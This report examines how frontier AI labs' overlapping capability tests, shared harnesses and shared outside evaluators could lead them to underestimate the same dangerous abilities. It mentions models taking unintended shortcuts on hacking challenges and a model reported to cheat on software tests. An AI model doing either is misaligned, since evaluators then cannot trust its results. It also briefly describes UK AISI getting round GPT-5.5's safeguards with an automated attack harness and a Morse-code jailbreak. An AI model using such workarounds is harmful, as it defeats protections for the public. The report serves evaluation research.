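# How shared capability testing can lead frontier AI labs to underestimate the same abilities

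## What does a capability test measure, and what counts as underestimating?

In a capability test, a developer or an outside tester gives an AI model a set of tasks and records which ones it completes. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before releasing a model and focus most on abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, every member firm has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a lab's own policy calls for further assessment or stronger safeguards. If a test result understates a model's ability, the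 lab can miss that the model has crossed a threshold.

Labs also share many of their tests, methods and outside testers, so several labs could overlook the same ability at once. Whether they do is a separate question from whether tests tend to underestimate abilities, because one lab's tests could miss a great deal that its competitors' tests catch.

### One test from start to finish

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a hacking test in detail. Well before running the model, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past fifteen years and asked specialists to estimate the resources attackers had needed for each phase. It used threat intelligence and expert advice to identify four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. It then worked with an outside partner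 to write 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must complete a break-in to reach a hidden piece of text.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain the general logic of such tests in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, decide which lesser abilities would appear first, and design proxy tasks for those abilities. The score therefore measures performance on the proxy tasks, and using results from a dozen puzzles to judge whether a system could carry out real attacks requires further assumptions.

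Someone then has to choose which version of the model to test, since a lab produces many during development. Google DeepMind tested several and reported the hacking result for the final one. Outside testers worked on an earlier version that the company calls similar. Based on its general benchmarks, the company argues that the final version was not materially more capable.

The model also needs a harness (or scaffold), the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Google DeepMind's harness prompted the model to think about its plans and adjust them, and let it run commands and Python scripts and search the web. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a model may finish a long task with a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, even if it never finishes that task with a simpler one. Testers use the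 term elicitation for drawing out a model's best performance through the harness, prompts, tools or extra training.

The inference budget is the amount of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money the model may use on a task. Here it was between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. The scoring rule was generous, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt captured the flag. That suits a test of misuse, since an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once.

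Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 by finding an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both without the shortcut, and counted them as solved.

The score of eleven out of twelve crossed an "alert threshold", an early warning level that Google DeepMind sets below the critical level for cyberattacks. The company then used a newer set of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks, with several stages to complete in order. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them end to end. Google DeepMind called those results preliminary and concluded from them that the model was below the critical level. It also found no critical level reached in any other area, judged the model acceptable for deployment, and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

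### Why a success proves more than a failure

The eleven successes in that story are stronger evidence of what the model can do than the thirteen failures are of what it can't. Completing a task by the intended route proves that a model can do at least that task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also result from a clumsy harness, a small budget, a bad prompt, or a refusal.

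*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. With better scaffolding or further training, a system may succeed at a task it previously failed. For example, a new harness raised the share of one class of software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 71%.

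If a model captures a particular flag in 1% of its attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and 200 attempts will all fail about 13% of the time. Ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%, while 200 straight failures lower that limit to about 1.5%. A long run of failures is therefore real evidence about what the model can do in the harness tested, but it doesn't limit what the same model would do in another.

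Few people dispute that a model can fail a test and still have the capability being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results released with the model, says that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Labs still rely on failures when making release decisions. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need treatment as a "Critical" biological risk because the model did not cross the indicative threshold on any of four tests. This is understandable, since a lab has to decide on some evidence, but the reliability of its conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

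### Too low compared with what?

"Underestimating" is a useful term only relative to a stated standard. If every result is a lower bound, every test underestimates in a trivial sense, because someone with unlimited time and money could always get a little more out of the model. A sensible standard is what a capable user with a given budget could get from the model after release. OpenAI comes close to this standard in its advice that outside testers should use the harness, tools and budget "a capable user would reasonably use". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades the labs' policies, applies a similar standard for hostile users, requiring that elicitation match the efforts of potential threat actors. One framework got half marks on that criterion because it listed suitable methods but did not connect them to what attackers might do.

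Let *S(h, b)* be the share of tasks that a model solves with harness *h* and budget *b*. The lab measures *S* for only one harness and budget. A user can obtain the highest value of *S* over all the harnesses and budgets available to them. The test underestimates what the model can do for that user by the difference between these two values.

Suppose a lab gives its model 100 hacking tasks, with a plain harness and $10 per task, and the model solves 40, below the lab's threshold of 50. A hobbyist who downloads the same harness and spends the same amount will also get 40, so the test is accurate for the hobbyist. A criminal group builds a harness with memory and retries, spends $200 per task, and gets 65. For the group, the lab's score is 25 points too low, and the model's abilities are above the threshold rather than below it. A claim that a lab "underestimated" its model is therefore incomplete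 without the user and the budget, and preferably a date, because harnesses improve after release.

This standard also makes the problem of failures easier to handle. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit, not everything the system could ever do. In principle, a strong test team can outdo the likely attackers, particularly if it has means they lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations manage this, and they point out that the advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights, the files that make it up. However, a system acting on its own account might use abilities that no human tester had found, and a comparison with human users would not reveal them.

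Careful elicitation can overestimate a model as well as underestimate it. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, tells evaluators in its guidelines to look for failures that are easy to fix and correct for them. It warns that they may still underestimate a model if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure, or overestimate it if they wrongly dismiss a genuine failure as easy to fix.

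### Three ways to miss an ability

The simplest way to miss an ability is not to test for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists the usual forms: tests leave out relevant abilities, cover too narrow a range of conditions, or assess parts separately when the trouble comes from combining them. Google DeepMind's older challenges had the last of these limits. They tested single skills, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, and could not show whether a model would combine those skills, so the company commissioned the newer set. Omissions are harder to fix when nobody has thought of the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after release. This was more a failure of safeguards than a hidden ability, but it too went unnoticed because the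 testers had not thought to check for it.

A lab can also test for the right ability but elicit it weakly, and refusals are an easily overlooked cause. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%), well under the threshold of 48 (80%) that OpenAI takes from an expert baseline. However, the model had declined or sidestepped 16 questions, and ten correct answers among those would have been enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting all 16 as correct, which raised the score to 90%. A reader who saw only the raw score would have concluded that the model fell below the threshold.

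Finally, the test itself may fail to detect the ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled human's working time) that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements in that range as unstable. Such a suite can hardly distinguish a very good model from an even better one. At the low end, if only a complete attack counts, as in the figure of 0 out of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, a model that gets through most of the stages scores the same zero as one that never gets started. Grading can also be inaccurate. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, could not trace causes accurately enough, and added a second AI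 agent to check the work.

These failures affect scores differently. An untested ability has no score. Weak elicitation produces a low score that rises when someone spends more or changes the harness. When a test has reached its limit, further effort doesn't change the score. Each failure therefore needs a different remedy. For example, tripling the budget won't help a lab that lacks a test for the ability.

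### Similar scores and similar errors

Suppose that two labs publish nearly identical results on the same hacking test. It is tempting to see the influence of common methods, and perhaps a common mistake. But the models may simply be about equally good, in which case the scores ought to agree. What matters is the gap between the measured and the obtainable performance, and whether that gap is similar too. Four invented labs, all judged by the same kind of user, show how far the two things can come apart:

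| Lab | Measured score | Obtainable score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| B | 41 | 66 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 25 |

Labs A and B appear similar in public, but only B has misjudged its model substantially. Labs C and D have misjudged their models by equal amounts, even though they appear very different in public.

Published benchmark scores give only measured performance, so they cannot prove by themselves that a lab underestimated its model. Obtainable performance becomes known only when somebody retests the model with better methods or when users discover the ability after release. Labs can have missed the same ability only if each of their models had it, because a low score is correct for a model that lacked it.

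Agreement between testers also needs careful interpretation. Google DeepMind compared its outside testers' findings with its own and found them consistent on cyberattacks. The outside testers chose their own methods, so the agreement is some evidence that the findings are right. How strong that evidence is depends on whether they could have found something the company's staff had missed, because two teams that miss the same things will also agree.

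When labs all underestimate the same ability, they lose a means of correction, because each sees its own low result confirmed by the others. If only one lab is wrong, a competitor's higher score on a comparable model can expose the mistake. So can an outsider who reads the lab's published tests and suggests better ones, which *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims as a benefit of publication.

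## Which tests and testing methods do the labs have in common?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, publishes the broadest comparison of the labs' tests. The summer 2026 edition of its safety index lists the dangerous-capability tests that each of nine companies had reported for a recent model. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had reported almost none, which leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to compare.

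The table below covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark and Grok 4.1. Meta's column also draws on two of the company's own reports, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026). These reports name tests that the index describes only by subject, and they cite OpenAI's published scores on two tests that the index doesn't list. The labs release new models every few months, so the table may not apply to later ones.

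| Field | Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | with images | 350 held-out questions, with images | multiple choice | multiple choice, several right answers | text-only questions |
| Biology | LAB-Bench | – | ProtocolQA, as open questions | Cloning Scenarios and others | ProtocolQA, SeqQA | – |
| Biology | SecureBio's DNA-design tasks | screening evasion | – | – | three tasks, including screening evasion | – |
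| Biology and chemistry | WMDP | – | – | – | yes | text-only questions |
| Cyber | Cybench | 35 challenges | – | – | 40 challenges | yes |
| Cyber | CyberGym | 1,507 tasks | published score | – | 1,507 tasks | – |
| Cyber | ExploitGym | – | published score (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – | 869 tasks | – |
| Cyber | Irregular's atomic challenges | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Cyber | CyScenarioBench | – | yes | – | yes | – |
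| Cyber | WMDP (cyber questions) | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Cyber | UK AISI's simulated networks | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| AI research | MLE-bench | – | 30 competitions | – | yes | – |
| Biology and chemistry | Tests that one lab lists | long virology tasks; sequence modelling and design | tacit knowledge; TroubleshootingBench; biochemistry knowledge; protein binders; DNA design | open-ended questions; wet-lab trial | molecular biology test; human pathogens test; BioDesign Tools; "bottleneck" tests | none named |
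| Cyber | Tests that one lab lists | Firefox exploits | own capture-the-flag set; CVE-Bench; cyber range; VulnLMP | older and newer "key skills" sets | own capture-the-flag set; social engineering | none named |
| AI research | Tests that one lab lists | two internal suites | Monorepo-Bench; research debugging; OPQA | RE-Bench | AIRS-Bench | none named |

### Twelve shared tests out of 41

A test counts as shared here if at least two of the five labs list it in any form, whether the lab or an outside tester ran it. A set of tasks counts as one test, even if a lab used only part of it. The count leaves out free-form probing by experts, staff surveys, bug bounties, tests of refusals or misalignment, and outside evaluations whose tasks nobody has named.

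By that rule, the labs list 41 tests and share 12 of them, or 29%. They share 7 of the 16 cyber tests, 4 of the 17 biology and chemistry tests, and 1 of the 8 AI research tests. Only the virology test appears in all five columns, and only three others (LAB-Bench, Cybench and CyberGym) appear in three columns.

The overlap looks larger when each lab's tests are counted separately. Each of xAI's four named tests is also used by at least one other lab, as are 11 of Meta's 18, 5 of Anthropic's 10, 8 of OpenAI's 20 and 2 of Google DeepMind's 7. No other lab is listed as using any of Google DeepMind's named cyber tests.

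Meta uses 11 of the 12 shared tests. Without Meta, the other four labs share 5 of 34 tests, or 15%. Meta may borrow more tests than the other labs do, but it also names its tests more fully. The index describes some of xAI's questions only by subject, such as genetic cloning and reading scientific papers, and those could come from LAB-Bench or from somewhere else. The 29% figure is therefore rough, and fuller disclosure could raise or lower it.

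### The same name can cover different tests

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. In this test, the model has to work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Many of the questions include images, and xAI uses only the ones that don't. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research. In its ProtocolQA task, the model has to find the error in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI turned this task into 108 short-answer questions and used 19 PhD-level scientists as a baseline. The short-answer format removes the hints that a list of options gives, so OpenAI's and Meta's scores don't measure quite the same thing.

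The number of tasks in the shared cyber tests also varies. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic ran 37 of them on Claude Opus 4.6 and 35 on Opus 4.7, while Meta ran all 40. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry an attack across several machines without help. GPT-5.4 was tested on 11 scenarios from an earlier version, and Muse Spark on 10. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Meta reports that it has 869 tasks, while R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* reports 898.

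CyberGym seems the most uniform of the shared tests, since Anthropic and Meta both ran all 1,507 tasks, in which the model reproduces known flaws in real open-source software. But Meta cautions that each developer used its own settings and harness, so comparisons between labs are approximate.

These variations make it less likely that one faulty question or awkward format misleads every lab in the same way, but they don't help detect an ability that the whole test leaves out. For instance, the test won't show how well a model reads a photograph of a failed experiment if a lab drops the image questions, and it won't show any of the five labs an ability that isn't used in virology troubleshooting.

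### Different names can cover similar tests

The labs' tests are also more alike than a count by name suggests, because all five labs test biology partly through written troubleshooting questions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a smaller sibling of GPT-5.5, lists four biology tests: the virology test, ProtocolQA, a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 52 protocols that experts wrote down from their own laboratory work, with three questions on each. Twelve PhD-level scientists supplied the baseline, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. The questions are new, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers, but TroubleshootingBench is still a written test of fixing experiments, like the virology test.

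Capture-the-flag exercises are just as common. Anthropic and xAI use Cybench, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own sets, and Meta uses Cybench together with a set of 198 public and private challenges. All five labs get much of their knowledge of their models' hacking ability from puzzles with a definite end point. Several labs have found these puzzles too easy for their newest models. Anthropic reported that frontier models had solved nearly all such tests, and Meta now gives its harder tests only to models that do well on its two sets.

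The labs differ more in how they test biological design. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on tasks in which a model predicts the function of a biological sequence and designs new ones. Opus 4.7 did worse than Claude Mythos Preview on both tasks, and Anthropic cited this as evidence that Opus 4.7 falls below its threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to pick out proteins that bind to 43 targets and to design DNA that attracts 11 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. It compared the DNA designs with those of a specialised program. Meta built its own set of five tasks with specialist biology software. The three labs thus test roughly the same skill with unrelated tasks, so a weakness in one set needn't exist in the others.

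Google DeepMind's column contains the only trial in a physical laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google DeepMind cited the preliminary results because written tests measure hands-on laboratory skill poorly. The trial was still a shared effort, since the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, co-funded and coordinated it. It also used an older model than the one Google DeepMind was releasing. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has mentioned no randomised trial of this sort since the GPT-5 system card, and Anthropic ran trials with human participants for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. If the joint trial underestimated how much models help novices in the laboratory, few other results would reveal the error.

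The labs have least in common in how they test AI research ability, partly because they draw on private material. OpenAI tests its model on 41 real bugs from its own experiments and on 20 problems that each held up its staff for at least a day. Google DeepMind uses five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, and leaves out the two that need internet access. Anthropic runs internal test suites but bases its threshold decision instead on the pace of capability growth and on staff judgement about whether the model could replace researchers. Two of the labs use MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions.

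The overlap has changed since the previous edition of the index, from late 2025. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used parts of LAB-Bench, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software. For the 2026 models, Anthropic no longer lists LAB-Bench, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists SWE-bench Verified. Google DeepMind listed WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta, by contrast, named no tests for Llama 4 but many for Muse Spark. The three older programmes seem to be replacing public tests with private ones, though two editions are weak evidence of a trend.

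### Harnesses, budgets and guidance

Labs can use the same testing methods even when their tests differ. For example, two labs could ask their models different questions through the same weak harness and underestimate both models.

The best-documented agent design that the labs share is ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons about its next step, takes an action, reads the result and starts again. Meta's ReAct-style agents use a command line and Python in cyber tests and specialist software in biology tests. ReAct is also one of a few harnesses that METR uses. Google DeepMind used another METR harness, Modular, for RE-Bench with few changes, but wrote its own harness for hacking tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their models tools on a Linux machine. The labs' setups have similar components, but the documents don't show that all of them use the same loop.

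There is even less evidence on software frameworks. Inspect is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models. Inspect runs a set of tasks, connects the model to its tools and records the results. The late-2025 index mentions it for xAI's Grok 4, and OpenAI notes that METR moved to it from an older system, Vivaria. This evidence covers only one of the five labs and one outside evaluator. A shared framework is also less likely than a shared loop to make labs miss the same abilities, because testers can run a good agent or a poor one inside Inspect.

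The labs have no common token limit, and the number of attempts they allow also varies. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and estimated how often the model would succeed at least once in 12 tries. Meta reported Cybench results for anything from one to 30 tries. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 or 100 million tokens, depending on the test. Labs do share some limits when they use the same test. Anthropic and Meta both report a single attempt per task on CyberGym, and OpenAI and Meta both report ExploitGym results for a two-hour limit. Shared limits make scores easier to compare, but each lab's headline score then leaves out what its model would have done with more attempts or more time.

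Industry guidance is looser. The Frontier Model Forum's report on cyber risks is based on discussions among experts from member firms, and it presents the resulting thresholds and testing methods as an emerging consensus. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* likewise describes how firms across the field test for dangerous capabilities, rather than any one firm's method. Europe's code of practice for AI developers goes further on one point, committing its signatories to elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers. The code doesn't specify a technique, so two labs can comply with quite different harnesses.

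### What the labs disclose about elicitation

The 2026 index has a separate sheet on how clearly each company explains its elicitation. The table lists the techniques that the Future of Life Institute found in each model's documents.

| Technique | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More thinking or more attempts | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Harness with tools | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
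| Managing the model's context on long tasks | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Model version that refuses less | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Questioning over several turns | – | yes, by outside testers | yes | – | – |
| Fine-tuning to raise scores on the task | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means only that the institute did not record the technique. OpenAI, for example, has a dash for managing context but describes the method in its own guidance on evaluations. Google DeepMind has a dash for model versions that refuse less, though it gives its outside testers a model with the relevant safety filters switched off. It also refers readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for most details about Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they have to assume the methods carried over.

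The labs' disclosures vary as much in depth as in range. Meta publishes how its cyber scores change with the number of attempts and tokens, so readers can judge whether more of either would have helped. Anthropic reports using extended thinking in most of its biology and chemistry tests but not in its cyber tests, where it kept the default settings and gave the model a tool for pausing to think. xAI states that it tested a version without safeguards and discloses little else, so its low scores are hard to interpret.

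The empty bottom row may matter most. It shows that none of the five companies reports fine-tuning a model to score higher on a dangerous-capability test. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and the European code lists it among its examples of good elicitation. A version that refuses less has usually had some extra or different training too, but that training reduces refusals without teaching the model to do the task better. The companies may fine-tune for higher scores privately. If they don't, all five leave out the same technique, which would be a clearer case of a shared weakness than any overlap in the names of tests.

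### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published a playbook for outside evaluators on 29 May 2026. It mainly recommends that evaluators decide what they want to claim before they choose a harness, and it distinguishes three kinds of claim.

One claim is that a system can do a type of task when the tester tries hard to draw out its best performance. To test this claim, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness, tools and budget. The evaluator should report these, along with the time and cost, and explain why the set-up is a fair proxy for the claimed capability.

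To show that one system outperforms another, evaluators need to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. They can use the same harness for both systems or choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance. OpenAI cites METR as an example of good practice. After METR changed its task suite and software, it retested models so that a difference in scores would reflect the models rather than the changes to the test.

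The remaining kind of claim is that a system's safeguards hold against attack. To test it, the tester should build the strongest attack that the expected adversary could carry out. UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5. It found a way round the safeguards, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a harness that applied the same method across many requests and turns. Simple prompting would have tested the safeguards against a much weaker attacker.

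OpenAI warns that a standardised harness, though useful for comparisons, can understate what a model can do. Its example is compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model keeps the information it needs. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks with compaction, so an evaluator whose standard harness lacked it would have reported a lower score. OpenAI calls such avoidable losses a measurement failure. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, it wants evaluators to report the result as a lower bound.

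Every developer ran CyberGym with its own harness, so by the playbook's definitions the published scores compare whole systems, and a difference of a few points doesn't establish which model is better at finding flaws. Meta states that it aims for "maximum elicitation", yet it runs its cyber tests with a ReAct-style agent. It adds compaction and reports larger budgets, which supports its claim, but under the playbook it would also need to explain why this agent is a credible stand-in for the best that a capable user could build.

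### Does a common floor help?

OpenAI also asks evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" for its models. It wants them to run at least a baseline through the agent that customers are likely to use, and not rely only on a stripped-down interface. OpenAI concedes that a harness tailored to every task and system would draw out more capability, but considers that impractical.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose three evaluators test the same model, each with their own harness. The model would score 45 with Codex, and a capable user could get it to score 65.

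| What the evaluators run | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Average gap to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own harness only | 30 | 38 | 50 | 25.7 |
| Own harness and Codex, keeping the better score | 45 | 45 | 50 | 18.3 |
| Codex only | 45 | 45 | 45 | 20 |

With the floor in place, each evaluator reports the higher of two scores, so no evaluator's gap can grow. The average gap shrinks, and the range of gaps narrows from 15 to 35 points to 15 to 20. The evaluators become more alike only because the weakest of them improve, so in this case the trade is a good one.

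The bottom row shows the worrying case. Building a good harness takes money and time, so an evaluator who has met the floor may stop there. The average is still better than with no floor, but the third evaluator's score of 50, the only evidence that Codex was missing something, is gone. All three evaluators now report 45, so their results appear to confirm one another. If the lab's threshold were 48, the model would have crossed it in the first two rows but not in the last.

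OpenAI guards against this to some extent by asking for "at least" Codex and separately sending evaluators advice on getting the most out of its models. It gives no before-and-after results, so outsiders can't tell whether evaluators treat Codex as a starting point or as enough.

The request also covers only OpenAI's models, so by itself it makes evaluators' methods more alike for one company without changing how the other four labs' models are tested. That could change if evaluators use Codex on other companies' models too, and OpenAI does suggest its open-source version as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents. Even then, it is far from certain that the other labs would be wrong by similar amounts. OpenAI cites a benchmark, CORE-Bench, on which switching to Anthropic's Claude Code harness changed the measured performance, and a harness built around one company's models may work badly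 with another's. If so, a common harness would produce unequal gaps between measured and actual ability. The gaps would be largest for the models it fits worst, and the labs behind those models would benefit most from also running their own harness.

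## What follows when several labs rely on the same outside evaluators?

A lab can check its own tests by letting an outside organisation test the same model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three forms of this work: outsiders may confirm the lab's results by reviewing or repeating its tests, supply skills and staff that the lab lacks, or test the model with their own methods. Repeating a weak test tends to miss the same abilities, so using different methods has the best chance of revealing them.

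However, the Forum notes that few organisations can do such work well, and the same few serve several labs. An evaluator may use methods that are independent of each lab's own, yet use the same methods for all its clients.

### Who tests whose models

The table below shows which models each of six evaluators tested in 2025 and 2026. It draws on two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, METR's list of its own reports, and disclosures about Irregular.

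| Evaluator | Main subjects | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | autonomy, AI research | Claude 3.7, Opus 5.5 | GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others | – | – |
| Apollo Research | deception, scheming | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
| SecureBio | biology | – | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | – | Muse Spark |
| Irregular | hacking | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | a Gemini model | Muse Spark |
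| UK AISI | hacking, biology, misalignment | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | – | – |
| US CAISI | hacking, biology, chemistry | – | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | – | – |

US CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden aims. Apollo and Irregular have each worked with four labs, so the overlap is widest in tests of deception and hacking. METR's partnerships are narrower. Since the start of 2025, it has published eight reports with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and three on Chinese models without the developers' involvement.

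xAI has no column because it names no evaluators. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outsiders had tested Grok 4 but did not identify them, and its model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any outside testing. Google DeepMind also withheld the names for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it named Apollo Research and two security firms, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Even the labs that name evaluators may leave some out. When the institute asked who had tested Opus 4.7, Anthropic listed only UK AISI, although the model also ran in an environment built by Irregular. Google DeepMind's answer for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't mention Irregular either, but it gives its three names only as examples. A lab may not count a firm as an outside evaluator if the firm only supplies a test environment. The table therefore shows the minimum possible overlap.

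Labs depend on a shared evaluator to different degrees. OpenAI had Irregular, both government institutes and a group of outside experts test GPT-5.5's hacking ability. Meta named only Irregular as an outside tester of hacking ability. If Irregular's tests missed something, any of OpenAI's three other outside testers could have caught it, while Meta has disclosed no other outside tester that could have done so.

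### The conditions evaluators work under

The Future of Life Institute asked the companies what access they gave outside testers before release. The answers below are about the 2026 models, except xAI's, which are about Grok 4 in 2025. A "helpful-only" model is trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
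| Longest continuous access | no answer | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | no answer | over 5 weeks |
| Deepest access | no answer | helpful-only | safety filters off | helpful-only | helpful-only |
| Limits on queries | no answer | raised but capped | raised but capped | raised but capped | raised but capped |
| Publication of findings | after company review | company approves pre-release results | company writes its own summary | no answer | after company review |
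| Payment | no answer | offered to all | yes | no answer | no answer |

The times given are the longest any evaluator received, and many get less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account of what went wrong in its tests, gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, in which the firm runs at least thousands of simulations. The longest period Google DeepMind gives evaluators has also shrunk, from between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only a few days, a tester has little chance to design new tasks for a model, fix a harness that suits it badly, or repeat a run that failed for a trivial reason.

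Caps on queries further limit what a tester can find in a short testing period. Labs don't publish their caps, but suppose one allows a tester 50 million tokens a day, and one attempt at a long hacking task takes 100 million, the most that UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5. A tester with two weeks can make seven attempts, and a tester with three days can make one. If the model succeeds in 30% of attempts, the first tester has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success, but the second has only a 30% chance.

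Google DeepMind switches off the safety filters for its testers, but this doesn't remove the refusals that come from the model's training. Testers of a helpful-only model rarely face that problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that access to a model's written reasoning also helps, because testers can then tell a refusal from a genuine failure. OpenAI gives that access to evaluators who need it, and Anthropic gave it to UK AISI for Opus 4.7.

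No company reported letting outsiders fine-tune its model or work directly with its weights, although the institute's survey listed both as options. Testers who can only send prompts cannot find out what a little extra training would add. OpenAI ran this kind of test itself in 2025, when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outside organisations have the infrastructure for such work, so the company asked assessors to review its methods instead.

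A lab that controls publication can keep others from learning a score, even though it can't change the score itself. OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval to publish results from unreleased models, and OpenAI decides what goes into its system cards. Government institutes also choose to keep some of their findings private. These rules don't necessarily distort the results that are published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had published its own report after such a review and had found no substantive change to its conclusions. But a rival lab may never see an unexpectedly high result that it could have learned from.

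Payment could influence how thoroughly a firm tests, because a firm that wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass its client. It also has a reason to find what others miss, since its reputation depends on that. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both state that payment never depends on the findings, and neither the survey nor OpenAI's account describes a case where payment lowered a result. OpenAI listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it still depends on the labs' cooperation because it uses access and tokens provided by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

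Several of these limits would remain if every lab hired a different evaluator. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all cap queries, and none of them reports fine-tuning by outside evaluators, so outside results for all three could be too low for similar reasons. Sharing an evaluator adds the risk that its mistakes directly affect several labs' tests.

### The Irregular incidents

That happened in 2026 at Irregular. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the firm in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs, and it has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

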